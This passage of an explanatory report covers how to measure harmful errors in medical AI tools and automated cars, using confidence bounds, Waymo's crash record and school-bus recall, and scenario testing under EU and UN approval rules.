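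Staff still have to correct the other errors. If one harmful error is as bad as w other errors, the weighted total is 1,950 + 50w for System A and 300 + 200w for System B. System A has the lower total when w is greater than 11, so a hospital that would accept more than 11 minor corrections to avoid one harmful error should choose A. Almost anyone would accept far more than 11 to avoid an error that could kill someone.

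### What an average can hide

A system with a low overall rate of harmful errors can also be dangerous for a particular group. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 decisions concern patients with severe kidney disease, and 30 of System A's 50 harmful errors occur in those decisions. The harmful error rate is then 6 per cent for these patients and about 0.2 per cent for everyone else. If System B's rate is 2 per cent for all patients, the hospital should use A for most patients but not for those with severe kidney disease.

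Something similar can happen with driving conditions. In *When and How Severely*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) tested Alpamayo R1, a model that plans a car's path from camera images and explains the plan in words. They distorted the images from 1,996 real driving clips in eight ways, including fog, changed brightness and four levels of random noise (10, 30, 50 and 70).

The researchers first looked for the highest noise level at which the average path error stayed within 15 per cent of its value for clear images. Across all the clips, that level was 50. For steering to the right around an obstacle it was only 30, while the error for stopping at signals and crossing junctions stayed within the limit even at 70. These differences are uncertain because there were only seven clips of steering around an obstacle, and in one calculation the overall average missed the limit at level 70 by just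 5 millimetres.

Stop signals and lane keeping differed more clearly in the severity of errors. Distortion changed the model's explanation in about a quarter of runs in both situations. Among those runs, the planned path moved by a very large distance in 11.8 per cent of cases at stop signals but only 2.9 per cent when keeping in lane. These cases made up roughly 2.9 per cent of all stop-signal runs and 0.8 per cent of all lane-keeping runs. A wrong decision to stop or go changes the path far more than a slight drift within a lane. Yet stop signals had looked safer on average path error, since the model tolerated more noise there.

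Priyadershi and Frtunikj work for NVIDIA, which supplied the clips, and they measured changes in the planned path, not collisions. Their result still shows why a developer should set limits for each important condition. The developer should use the hazard analysis to choose those conditions before testing, because a team that divides its results into enough groups will find one that looks bad by chance. Each group also needs enough cases to support a conclusion.

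### Disagreement about harm

Ranking errors by harm requires someone to judge the harm, and experts often disagree. In *Retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability in text-based radiology question answering* (Farajiamiri, Sopa and colleagues, 2026), two radiologists and a senior trainee graded 572 wrong answers as low, moderate or high severity. Their average agreement was 46 per cent, compared with the 34 per cent expected by chance (a kappa of 0.18). Reviewers in *Large language models show distinct multidimensional performance profiles and variable reproducibility* also agreed less about harm than about any other quality they rated.

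Harm is hard to rate partly because it depends on what happens next. A wrong diagnosis may matter little if the patient is due for another scan tomorrow, but a great deal if a surgeon is about to operate. Raters who see only a question and a wrong answer have to guess at the harm. They can agree more easily on whether a statement is true. The two orthodontic researchers, working independently, agreed on whether each of 53 responses contained an incorrect number, though they had written the criteria themselves.

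People can also disagree about the weights. *Structural error asymmetry and harm-weighted analysis of ChatGPT versus ICU Physicians* compared interpretations of blood acidity and gave the highest weight to falsely reassuring readings of mixed disorders. ChatGPT's average harm score was 0.184, nearly three times the physicians' 0.064. A team more worried about unnecessary treatment might have chosen different weights and found a different gap.

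Counting all errors equally is also a judgement about harm, because it treats an untraceable citation as being as bad as an invented treatment. Experts who disagree about the weights may still choose the same system when one is well ahead. In the hospital example, one expert might think a harmful error is 20 times as bad as a minor one and another might think it is 200 times as bad, but both would choose System A.

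Disagreement about which errors are harmful is more serious. If a stricter reviewer moved a tenth of each system's other errors into the harmful group, System A would have 245 harmful errors and System B 230, and B would be better on both counts. A hospital should therefore have several clinicians grade the errors independently, with access to the patient's details, and check whether each clinician's grading leads to the same choice of system.

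## What error counts and mileage can prove

A developer who has set a limit on harmful errors has to show that the system meets it. The more trials a system completes without a failure, the lower the failure rate the test can establish.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

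(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a hospital tries a medication tool on 300 clinical cases and finds no dangerous answers, the statistical rule of three puts the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the rate of dangerous answers at about 3/300, or 1 per cent. At that rate, a hospital that asks the tool 10,000 questions a year would get about 100 dangerous answers.

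The 95 per cent confidence describes the test. A tool with a failure rate above 1 per cent would pass all 300 cases less than 5 per cent of the time. That isn't the same as a 95 per cent probability that this particular tool is below 1 per cent, which also depends on what the hospital knew beforehand. (The intervals for the pancreatitis study were two-sided, which for a clean record means using about 3.7 instead of 3.)

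The illustrative requirement for a medication tool allowed at most one answer in 10,000 that could kill or permanently injure the patient. To support that limit, testers need 30,000 answers in a row without such an error. If a pharmacist spends five minutes on each, the review takes 2,500 hours. The limit also applied separately to patients over 75 and to patients with kidney disease, so each group needs 30,000 answers of its own. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so testers need about 47,000 answers in total.

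Reviewers also miss errors. If they notice only 80 per cent of the dangerous answers, the bound for 300 clean cases rises from 1 per cent to 1.25 per cent.

### Miles without a death

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, made the same calculation for cars. Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that an automated car is no worse, a developer needs

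3 ÷ (1.09 / 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

Even a safe car could easily fail this test. A car exactly as safe as the average human driver would average three deaths over that distance, so it would have only a 5 per cent chance of passing. A car ten times safer would pass about 74 per cent of the time. After one death, the distance needed rises to about 435 million miles.

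Testers need far fewer miles to show that a driving system is unsafe than to show that it is safe. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a track at the University of Michigan. The system showed only 6 of the 14 driving skills they checked and crashed about three times per 1,000 miles, which they put at roughly 1,000 times the human rate. At that rate, testers have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one crash in 1,000 miles.

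### When errors cluster

The rule of three assumes that each trial adds new information. Allaf and Ozcan's orthodontic audit collected 500 responses, but they came from asking five models the same 100 questions. Errors that could change treatment tended to fall on the same questions, with an intra-class correlation of 0.83. A correlation of 0 means that responses to the same question are no more alike than responses to different questions, and 1 means that the five models always match.

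Statisticians adjust for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of responses per question and ρ is the correlation:

1 + 4 × 0.83 = 4.32

500 / 4.32 ≈ 116

So the 500 responses carry about as much information as 116 independent ones. Allaf and Ozcan don't report this figure, which is calculated from their published correlation. It is probably too low, because their correlation describes an underlying tendency to err, and the yes-or-no results usually correlate less strongly. Their coding rules also produced some of the clustering, because they allowed an invented protocol to be counted only on certain questions.

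The adjustment makes the audit's main result less precise. Allaf and Ozcan report clinically serious errors in 13.0 per cent of responses, with an interval of 10.3 to 16.2 per cent that, as they note, ignores clustering. Adjusting the sample size to 116 responses widens the interval to about 8 to 20 per cent. If none of the 500 responses had contained a serious error, the adjustment would have raised the upper bound given by the rule of three from 0.6 to 2.6 per cent.

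For hallucinations of any kind the correlation was only 0.07, which leaves the equivalent of about 390 responses. The same test can therefore be informative about errors in general and much less informative about the dangerous ones. A hospital with time for 500 answers would learn more about dangerous errors from 500 different questions than from 100 questions asked five times each. (Repeated questions are useful for measuring consistency.)

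### The case for averages from real use

A test set contains only the situations its designers thought of, and few would have thought to include an insect landing on a car's rear camera. Cummings counts four types of self-driving crash and writes that developers had anticipated only two of them, missed detections and planning mistakes. The other two, false detections and mishandled surprises from other road users, became apparent once the cars were on public roads. Her figures for how often each type occurs are doubtful, but this point doesn't depend on them.

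In real use, a system also encounters each situation as often as it naturally occurs. A tester who stages 200 dangerous crossings and 200 ordinary ones can't estimate how many people the system would injure in a year without knowing how often each kind happens.

An average also reflects the harm a system prevents. A car that never drives drunk or tired avoids many crashes, which a list of its failures would not show. A city council deciding whether to allow robotaxis mainly needs to know whether fewer people will get hurt, and injuries per mile are the most direct evidence.

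### Waymo's crash rates

Waymo publishes the largest such record, which by June 2026 covered 271.3 million miles with no human driver in the car. The cars drove 92.1 million of those miles in Phoenix, 82.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67.1 million in Los Angeles, 21.1 million in Austin and 8.6 million in Atlanta.

The human benchmark comes from police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, because crash rates are higher in dense areas. It publishes confidence intervals as error bars. The intervals in the table are approximations based on crash counts inferred from Waymo's figures, and they don't include uncertainty in the human rate.

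| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower | 85–99% lower |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower | 79–85% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower | 77–85% lower |

The top row is based on about three Waymo crashes, compared with 58 expected at the human rate. Although three is a small number, a gap this wide is very unlikely to be due to chance.

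The reduction varied by type of crash. These are the main types among crashes with an injury.

| Type of crash | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% lower |
| Front of one vehicle into the rear of another | 169 | 88 | 48% lower |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% lower |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% lower |
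| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% lower |
| With a motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% lower |

Front-to-rear collisions make up about 48 per cent of Waymo's injury crashes and 17 per cent of the human ones, even though Waymo's cars have only about half as many per mile. The same problem affects Cummings's crash shares. (The category includes crashes in which the Waymo car hit the vehicle in front, so it can't show how often the cars brake for nothing.)

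### Outside checks and objections

The best outside check is *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US car insurers. It covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and found that Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer crashes than human drivers, counting only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. Based on 64 Waymo crashes, the 95 per cent interval for that reduction is roughly 59 to 75 per cent. IIHS also found 81 per cent fewer injury crashes, very close to Waymo's own figure. Waymo lists IIHS's chief research officer among its research partners, so the check isn't fully independent.

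IIHS found that Waymo's crash rate was 76 per cent below the human rate in Phoenix, 35 per cent below it in San Francisco and 4 per cent above it in Austin, though the Austin sample was small. Waymo reports a 90 per cent reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco. Both San Francisco figures may be right, because they cover different crashes and years, and Waymo's benchmark gives more weight to the busier districts. A single percentage for the whole fleet doesn't show how much the result depends on such choices.

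*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a comparison of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo. Injury claims for Waymo's cars were 92 per cent lower than for human-driven cars in general, and 90 per cent lower than for the newest human-driven cars. Modern safety equipment therefore explains little of Waymo's advantage.

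Human drivers and companies report crashes differently, which complicates the comparison, mostly to Waymo's disadvantage. According to IIHS, people don't report about half of all crashes and a third of those with injuries, while companies had to report even a car scraping its underside on a car-park ramp. IIHS judged only 22 per cent of the 736 crashes reported across all companies with the automation engaged to be serious enough for a person to have told the police. Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for unreported crashes. Without that correction, its reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 per cent instead of 82.

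The count of serious injuries, by contrast, may be too low, because Waymo relies on police reports to classify these crashes and marks a case as "unknown" if it can't get the report in time. Six more serious crashes would triple its total, although the rate would still be about 84 per cent below the human one. Other companies don't publish their driverless mileage, so a similar calculation isn't possible for them.

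Waymo's result covers a limited range of roads and conditions. Analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped. Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, includes no city with much snow and doesn't adjust for the time of day. It supports a claim about certain streets in five urban areas, and a developer would need other evidence to extend that claim to Boston in January.

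Cummings argues that claims of AI driving better than people are false, because every company uses remote staff and "all self-driving is human-assisted driving". Waymo replies that its remote staff give the car information on request, and that an outside audit found the arrangement sound. The crash rates describe the whole service, including the staff, so Cummings is right that they don't measure the software alone. They are still the relevant figures for passengers and pedestrians, who encounter the whole service. The rates might not hold if each remote worker covered many more cars.

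Waymo also changes its software often and combines the miles from every version. Recent versions account for much of the total, since the fleet drove about 37 per cent of its miles in the first half of 2026. But a version used for nine weeks at two million miles a week covers only 18 million miles. At the fleet's average rate, that distance would produce an average of 0.2 serious crashes. A version five times as dangerous would average one, which is too few to distinguish from chance.

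The record is too short to draw conclusions about deaths. Waymo's 271.3 million miles are close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but their figure assumes no deaths and uses a national death rate for human drivers that includes freeway driving. Waymo writes that it hasn't driven far enough to detect a significant difference in fatal crashes, so it counts them together with serious injuries.

### The school-bus recall

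In the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, because children may be crossing. On 22 September 2025 a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for such a bus and then drove around it, close to children getting off. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes the incident, which the regulator began investigating on 17 October. Because Waymo's cars had by then driven more than 100 million miles and were adding about two million a week, the regulator reasoned that similar incidents had likely happened before.

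Waymo explained the fault in a filing that NHTSA published as *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars have a feature that moves them out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A software version dated 20 August 2025, which most of the fleet received in mid-September, changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. The software then sometimes wrongly classified the car as blocking the bus, and the car drove on. This was a planning failure, because the car had detected the bus and begun to stop for it.

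Waymo's engineers found the cause in October, while investigating a rise in the number of cars passing buses. The company installed a fix between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles, on 10 December. It knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that, when the company announced the recall, its chief safety officer also said its cars had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. The fault does not contradict that figure, because passing a bus illegally without hitting anyone does not add to a crash rate.

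Other counts are higher than Waymo's 12. Tanya Topka, who heads NHTSA's defects office, wrote to the company about 19 incidents documented by the school district in Austin, Texas. For Atlanta, Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) gives six violations, while a school spokesperson told Education Week (2026) that there had been nine since May 2025. The counts differ partly because citations, incidents and violations aren't the same thing. But if any of the nine happened before the August software version, that version can't have been the only cause.

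At least four more violations followed the update, bringing Austin's total to at least two dozen by January 2026, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, gives a preliminary account of one violation, on 12 January, in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out.

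Five human drivers passed the same bus. Waymo told CBS News that its cars handle thousands of school-bus encounters a week and do better than people, and it pointed to more than 10,000 human violations a year in Austin. That may be true, but nobody can prove it from these totals without knowing how often human drivers met a stopped bus. A software fault can also affect every car running the same version, while one driver's lapse doesn't make another's more likely. However, Waymo can update its whole fleet in two weeks, which isn't possible with human drivers.

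On 9 November 2026 NHTSA announced a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had fixed the fault. Claims Journal reports that most of the incidents came after Waymo had finished the update. Waymo responded that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. The inquiry is still open. The January case shows that a car could pass a bus for a reason unrelated to the original fault.

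Waymo has also recalled its software for failures in other specific situations. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), from May, concerns cars that might slow but not stop for a flooded lane on a faster road. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), from July, concerns cars that could drive at speed into construction zones on freeways. Waymo's crash comparison excludes freeways.

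### Why the average barely moves

The injury rate of a fleet is a sum over situations:

R = Σ fᵢ × pᵢ × hᵢ

where fᵢ is how often situation i comes up per million miles, pᵢ is the chance that the system mishandles it, and hᵢ is the chance that the mistake injures someone. A rare situation adds little to R even if the system handles it badly.

A rough calculation shows how little the school bus fault would change the average injury rate. If "thousands" of encounters a week means 2,000, the 12 citations in about seven weeks come to one per 1,200 encounters. The true rate of violations was probably higher, since not every violation leads to a citation. If Waymo's cars meet 1,000 stopped buses per million miles and one illegal pass in 100 hits a child, the fault would raise the company's injury rate from 0.67 to about 0.68 per million miles, well within the uncertainty of the average. But if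 the fault lasted for 271 million miles, the cars would hit about two children.

Two injuries are few beside the 841 injury crashes that Waymo estimates its cars have avoided. That is a good reason to keep the cars on the road while the company corrects the fault, but not to leave the fault in place. Knowing the specific situation also makes narrower measures possible. The Austin school district asked Waymo to stop driving during the hours when school buses were running, but Waymo refused. Stopping during those hours would have removed the risk to the district's pupils and kept the service for the rest of the day.

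Engineers could have found the fault with a scenario test before any child was at risk, but only if they had staged the right conditions. At one failure per 1,200 encounters, a test of 300 ordinary encounters with a stopped bus would have more than a 75% chance of showing no failures. A test in which the car appeared to be blocking the bus would have been much more likely to reveal the fault. Now that engineers know the cause, they can run that test on every new software version. To judge from a crash average whether a correction worked, they would have to wait until the cars had driven many millions of miles.

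Waymo discovered the cause by counting how often its cars passed stopped buses, which gave it fleet evidence about a single situation. Such a count can reveal a problem without a crash, even one that no test designer foresaw. But someone has to choose what to count and record every encounter, including those that go well. This is harder in a hospital, where a wrong dose in a signed note triggers no alarm.

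## Testing automated driving with scenarios

Developers may have to drive millions of miles on the road to encounter the same dangerous situation twice. In a scenario test, they stage the situation and can repeat it with small changes to find where the system starts to fail. A standard motorway example is the cut-in, in which a slower vehicle moves into the lane just ahead of the automated car.

### From a sentence to a test run

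Engineers first describe a scenario in words, such as a slower van moving from the next lane into the automated car's lane without signalling. They then list the quantities that could vary and give each a range.

- Speed of the automated car: 50 to 70 miles an hour
- Speed of the van: 35 to 65 miles an hour
- Gap between them when the van starts to move over: 5 to 60 metres
- Time the van takes to change lanes: 2 to 6 seconds
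- Grip: from a dry road to one made slippery by heavy rain

Choosing one value from each range defines a concrete run. With ten values for each of the five quantities, there are 100,000 possible runs, so developers do most of them in simulation.

In one such run, the car is travelling at 30 metres per second (67 miles an hour) and the van at 20 (45 miles an hour), and the gap is 25 metres when the van visibly drifts. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), the EU's approval rule for driverless vehicles, defines time to collision for this case as the distance divided by the closing speed. Here that is 25 metres divided by 10 metres per second, or 2.5 seconds.

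Some cut-ins leave no driver enough room, so a collision alone doesn't show that the car drove badly. The pass rule needs a standard for which collisions a good driver could have avoided. UN Regulation 157, an earlier rule for systems that keep a car in its motorway lane, contains a model of a careful and competent driver. This driver notices the cut-in once the van's centre is 0.375 metres from the middle of its lane, then takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. Full braking, about 7.6 metres per second squared, comes 0.6 seconds later.

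1. For the first 1.15 seconds the model driver doesn't brake, and the gap shrinks by 11.5 metres.
2. While the braking builds up, the gap shrinks by another 5.5 metres and the closing speed falls to 7.7 metres per second.
3. Under full braking, the gap shrinks by a final 3.9 metres before the car is down to the van's speed.

The model driver needs about 21 metres to avoid the collision and has 25, so the automated car must avoid it too. The table shows three versions of the run, all with a 25-metre gap. The automated car brakes at 6 metres per second squared on the dry road, but on the slippery road neither it nor the model driver can brake harder than 4.

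| Version | Test car needs | Careful driver needs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry road, car brakes after 0.5 s | 13.3 m | 21.0 m | Neither hits the van: pass |
| Dry road, tracker briefly loses the van, car brakes after 1.8 s | 26.3 m | 21.0 m | Only the test car hits it, at a closing speed of 9 mph: fail |
| Slippery road, spray delays detection, car brakes after 1.4 s | 26.5 m | 26.9 m | Both hit it, at 8 and 9 mph: pass |

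The pass on the slippery road is too generous, because a careful driver would have slowed down in the rain before the van cut in. At 60 miles an hour instead of 67, the model driver would need only about 16 metres. A model that takes over at the moment of the cut-in doesn't account for this earlier slowing, so the pass rule also needs a standard for speed in bad weather. The EU rule requires the system to anticipate hazards, but leaves the details to be settled by the evidence.

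Regulation 157 also has a simpler test that needs no model driver. If the van's movement was visible for long enough beforehand, the car must avoid a collision whenever the time to collision, measured as the van enters the lane, is greater than

v/(2 × 6) + 0.35

where v is the closing speed in metres per second. At 10 metres per second the limit is 1.18 seconds, which is what a car needs if it responds in 0.35 seconds and brakes at 6 metres per second squared. The formula is easy to check, but it assumes grip that a slippery road may not provide.

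### Where scenarios come from

*Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Song, Ye and colleagues, 2025) groups the usual sources of test scenarios into expert knowledge, recorded data and automated search.

Recorded data includes crash records and recordings of ordinary driving. Crash records show which situations have hurt people, but they mostly describe human mistakes, such as a drunk driver drifting across the centre line. They rarely include mistakes an automated system might make, such as braking for a shadow. Recordings of ordinary driving show how often each situation arises and include unreported near misses, but they contain few extreme cases.

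Experts can add situations that haven't happened yet. For example, a hazard analysis might lead them to ask what the car does if a cyclist falls in front of it, and a developer can then test that.

In automated search, a program runs a scenario, records how close the car came to a collision, changes the values slightly and runs it again, keeping the changes that brought the car closer to a collision. Starting from the 25-metre cut-in, the search might show that the car copes with a 20-metre gap unless the van also brakes. Song and colleagues report that developers commonly use search to test both single modules and whole driving systems. Without a filter, a search tends to find crashes that no driver could have prevented, such as when a van swerves in five metres ahead. The careful-driver model is useful here too, because testers can use it to discard these crashes.

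### Recovering a real-world rate

Developers test dangerous cases far more often than a car would meet them in ordinary driving. To estimate a crash rate from these tests, they weight each result by how common its case is on the road.

Suppose that 1 cut-in in 1,000 is close and the rest are ordinary. A developer simulates 1,000 of each, and the car collides in 100 of the close ones and none of the others. The raw collision rate is 5 per cent. The weight for each run is

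w = share on the road / share in the test

which is 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 for a close cut-in and 0.999/0.5 = 1.998 for an ordinary one. The weighted rate is

(100 × 0.002 + 0 × 1.998) / 2,000 = 0.0001

or one collision in 10,000 cut-ins. Without oversampling, the developer would have needed about a million cut-ins to see 100 collisions. Feng and colleagues, in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), used a more elaborate version of this idea, training the surrounding traffic to create dangerous moments, and reported that it made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

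The estimate depends on the weights. If the recordings came from light traffic and 1 in 250 cut-ins is actually close, the true rate is one collision in 2,500 cut-ins, four times the estimate.

Wrong weights can also make a developer choose the wrong software. Suppose an update reduces the collision rate in close cut-ins from 10 to 6 per cent but adds one collision in every 10,000 ordinary cut-ins. If 1 in 1,000 cut-ins is close, the update raises the overall rate from 1.0 to 1.6 collisions per 10,000 cut-ins. If 1 in 250 is close, it lowers the rate from 4.0 to 3.4.

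Too few ordinary runs can also leave the estimate uncertain. By the rule of three, no collisions in 1,000 ordinary cut-ins is compatible with a collision rate of up to 0.3 per cent, 30 times the weighted estimate. The developer would need 30,000 collision-free ordinary runs to lower that bound to 1 in 10,000. Testing enough ordinary runs is especially important for false detections, which can make a car brake when there is no danger.

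### Scenarios aimed at false outputs

Most scenarios contain a hazard and test whether the car responds. A test for false outputs also needs runs with no hazard, in which the correct response is to keep driving. Each of these needs a matching run with a real hazard, because a car that never braked would pass every run without one.

| Staged condition | The car must not | Matching run |
|---|---|---|
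| Hard-edged shadow across an empty lane | Brake hard | A pedestrian in dark clothes stands in the shadow |
| Life-size picture of a person on the back of a bus | Brake as if the person were in the road | A real person steps out beside the bus |
| Low sun shining into the camera, road empty | Brake hard or swerve | A cyclist crosses in front of the sun |
| Phantom vehicle inserted into the software for half a second | Brake hard enough to endanger a car behind | A real vehicle pulls out |
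| Pedestrian's track deleted as they pass behind a van | Speed up towards the place where they will reappear | The same pedestrian with the track intact |

The tests of needless braking should include a following car, which the simulated junction of Nascimento and colleagues did not have.

Engineers can use shadows, sun and pictures to test whether the car makes a perception error, and they can insert phantom objects or delete tracked ones to test what happens after an error. They can insert the error into the raw camera and lidar data or, as Nascimento and colleagues do, into the list of objects that the perception system passes on. The second method doesn't show how often real sensors produce the error. Engineers also have to decide how long the error lasts. Nascimento and colleagues distinguish faults that last until someone repairs them, faults that happen once, and faults that come and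 go, such as a loose lidar connection that fails at certain temperatures.

If a certain kind of shadow produces a phantom in 1 pass out of 500, and an inserted phantom makes the car brake hard in 40 per cent of runs, the two rates together imply that the car will brake hard in about 1 pass out of 1,250. This estimate holds only if the inserted phantom is similar in size, position and duration to the ones that shadows produce.

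### Simulator, test track and public road

A simulator can repeat a dangerous run thousands of times without hurting anyone, but everything in it is a model, including the light, the tyres and the behaviour of other drivers. On a test track, the sensors, brakes and weather are real, but a dummy stands in for the pedestrian and each run takes minutes to set up. Public roads have real people and unexpected events, but the tester can't make another car cut in a particular way or repeat the event exactly, and a failure may injure someone.

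Developers therefore use track tests to check the simulator, which they then use to cover the ranges. For the cut-in, engineers might stage 20 runs on a track and measure the speeds, gaps and sideways movement. They would reproduce each run in simulation and compare when the software first detected the van, when it braked and how close the car came. The 20 runs should include some that the car nearly fails, because the simulator can match the track on easy cases but not near the limit. The runs should also be different from any the engineers used to adjust the simulator.

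If the closest distance in simulation differs from that on the track by up to a metre, a simulated pass with half a metre to spare proves little, and the developer should repeat that run on the track. The 13.3-metre stop in the example leaves nearly 12 metres to spare, so an error of one metre wouldn't change the result. Agreement in dry daylight doesn't show that the simulation is accurate for rain at night, which needs its own track runs.

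A simulator that reproduces a car's braking accurately isn't guaranteed to reproduce what the car perceives. A simulated shadow may have cleaner edges than a real one, for example, so the detection network could handle it correctly in simulation and fail outdoors. In *Mind the gap!* (2022), Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella compared a small physical self-driving vehicle with a faithful digital copy and still found important differences in behaviour. They also found test conditions in which the simulated results did carry over to the physical vehicle. The practical purpose of validation is to identify which tests can be run in simulation instead of on a track.

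### Tests against a model driver and a dummy

In *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022), Kusano and colleagues compare Waymo's software with the company's own model of a human driver who is unimpaired and always has their eyes on the conflict. They take scenarios from human crash data, Waymo's own driving and expert knowledge, and run them all in simulation, partly using sensor data recorded on tracks and roads. In every scenario, another road user starts the conflict and Waymo's software has to respond urgently.

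Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo, in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (2022), tested Waymo's software and the same attentive model driver in reconstructions of fatal crashes. The model driver avoided 62.5 per cent of the collisions, and the software avoided 75 per cent. The estimated risk of serious injury fell by 84 per cent with the model driver and 93 per cent with the software.

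The comparison is demanding, since few real drivers are always watching the right place. But the set of crashes was small, and the gap between 62.5 and 75 per cent amounts to a couple of collisions. The set also included only crashes that a human had failed to avoid, so it would leave out situations that people handle easily and software handles badly, such as a stopped school bus. Waymo also built the software, the simulator and the model driver. These results are good evidence that the software responds quickly to other people's mistakes, but only weak evidence about its own mistakes.

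Cummings ran track trials with an inflatable pedestrian, independently of any manufacturer. She tested driver-assistance systems in several recent car models, not robotaxis, so her finding that one system can't reliably detect a pedestrian doesn't apply to Waymo. The Physics Today interview doesn't include a failure rate for each car. If a couple of hundred runs were split evenly among, say, five cars, each would get 40, and a car that passed all 40 could still fail up to about 7.5 per cent of the time.

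AAA, the US motoring organisation, found a larger problem with automatic emergency braking at night. Streetsblog USA (2025) reports that the newest systems AAA tested failed to detect an adult dummy about 40 per cent of the time after dark, at around 25 miles an hour and in otherwise ideal conditions. More than 80 per cent of US pedestrian deaths between 2018 and 2022 happened on roads with limits of 35 miles an hour or more, where a car has less time to stop. Like Cummings's trials, the test covered driver-assistance systems, but it shows how much one change in conditions can affect performance.

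### What the approval rules require

The EU approval rule has applied since 2022 to driverless vehicles that serve a set area, run between fixed points or park themselves. Manufacturers have to cover ordinary traffic, critical situations and component failures. The rule's definition of a critical scenario includes low sun glaring into cameras, and its definition of operational safety includes shadows and false and missed detections.

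A manufacturer must document how it chose its scenarios, how credible its simulation tools are and how uncertain the results are. It must also show that the risk is no higher than with a manually driven vehicle in a comparable service. The vehicle must record the start of every emergency manoeuvre, along with the software version and, "as appropriate", the reason. This record could help an investigator determine whether a car braked for an obstacle that wasn't there, although the rule doesn't require it to include the raw sensor data.

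The EU's small-series scheme limits driverless vehicles to 1,500 registrations per type each year. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) prepares for lifting that limit, starting with cars that park themselves, and adds test scenarios for them. Testers place a small object in the car's path in up to eight positions, including behind a curve and near the top of a downward ramp. At parking speeds of up to 30 kilometres an hour (19 miles an hour), the car must avoid every collision with anything that is in its path, crosses it or cuts in, and the usual allowances for unavoidable crashes don't apply.

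The definition of the object used in these tests is circular, because the object represents the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect, and the manufacturer specifies its size. A system that can't detect a crawling child could therefore avoid being tested with one. The approval authority can prevent this, since it sets the pass and fail criteria and can demand more scenarios.

The UN's rules will reach many more countries. On 24 June 2026 its vehicle-standards forum adopted a framework for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers will have to show, with evidence from simulation, test tracks and real roads, that their system is at least as safe as a competent human driver. They will also have to validate their virtual tools.

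The new UN regulation for approving driverless vehicles, draft number 185, can't take effect before the end of January 2027, because a notice dated 30 July gives countries six months to object (United Nations, 2026). More than a fifth of the participating countries would have to object to stop it. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) had expected the rules to enter into force sooner, in about a month. The new rules also include a global technical regulation, on which NHTSA (2026) asked for public comment to help form the US position and inform possible US rules.

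Both UN drafts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case (a structured argument that the system is safe enough) and monitoring in use than on strict pass and fail criteria, a co-chair of the drafting group said in March, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations. The standard of the careful driver is also open to interpretation. In May the UK proposed guidance under which each manufacturer would explain how it applies the standard, using either a model driver or rules of good behaviour (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026)). Two companies' systems could then pass the same cut-in scenario while being judged against different model drivers.

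This flexibility suits systems as different as motorway lorries and city robotaxis, but approval will depend heavily on how closely the assessor examines the manufacturer's choices. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the FIA, the international motoring federation, called the rules a beginning "rather than the definitive validation" of the technology.

### Scenarios nobody has listed

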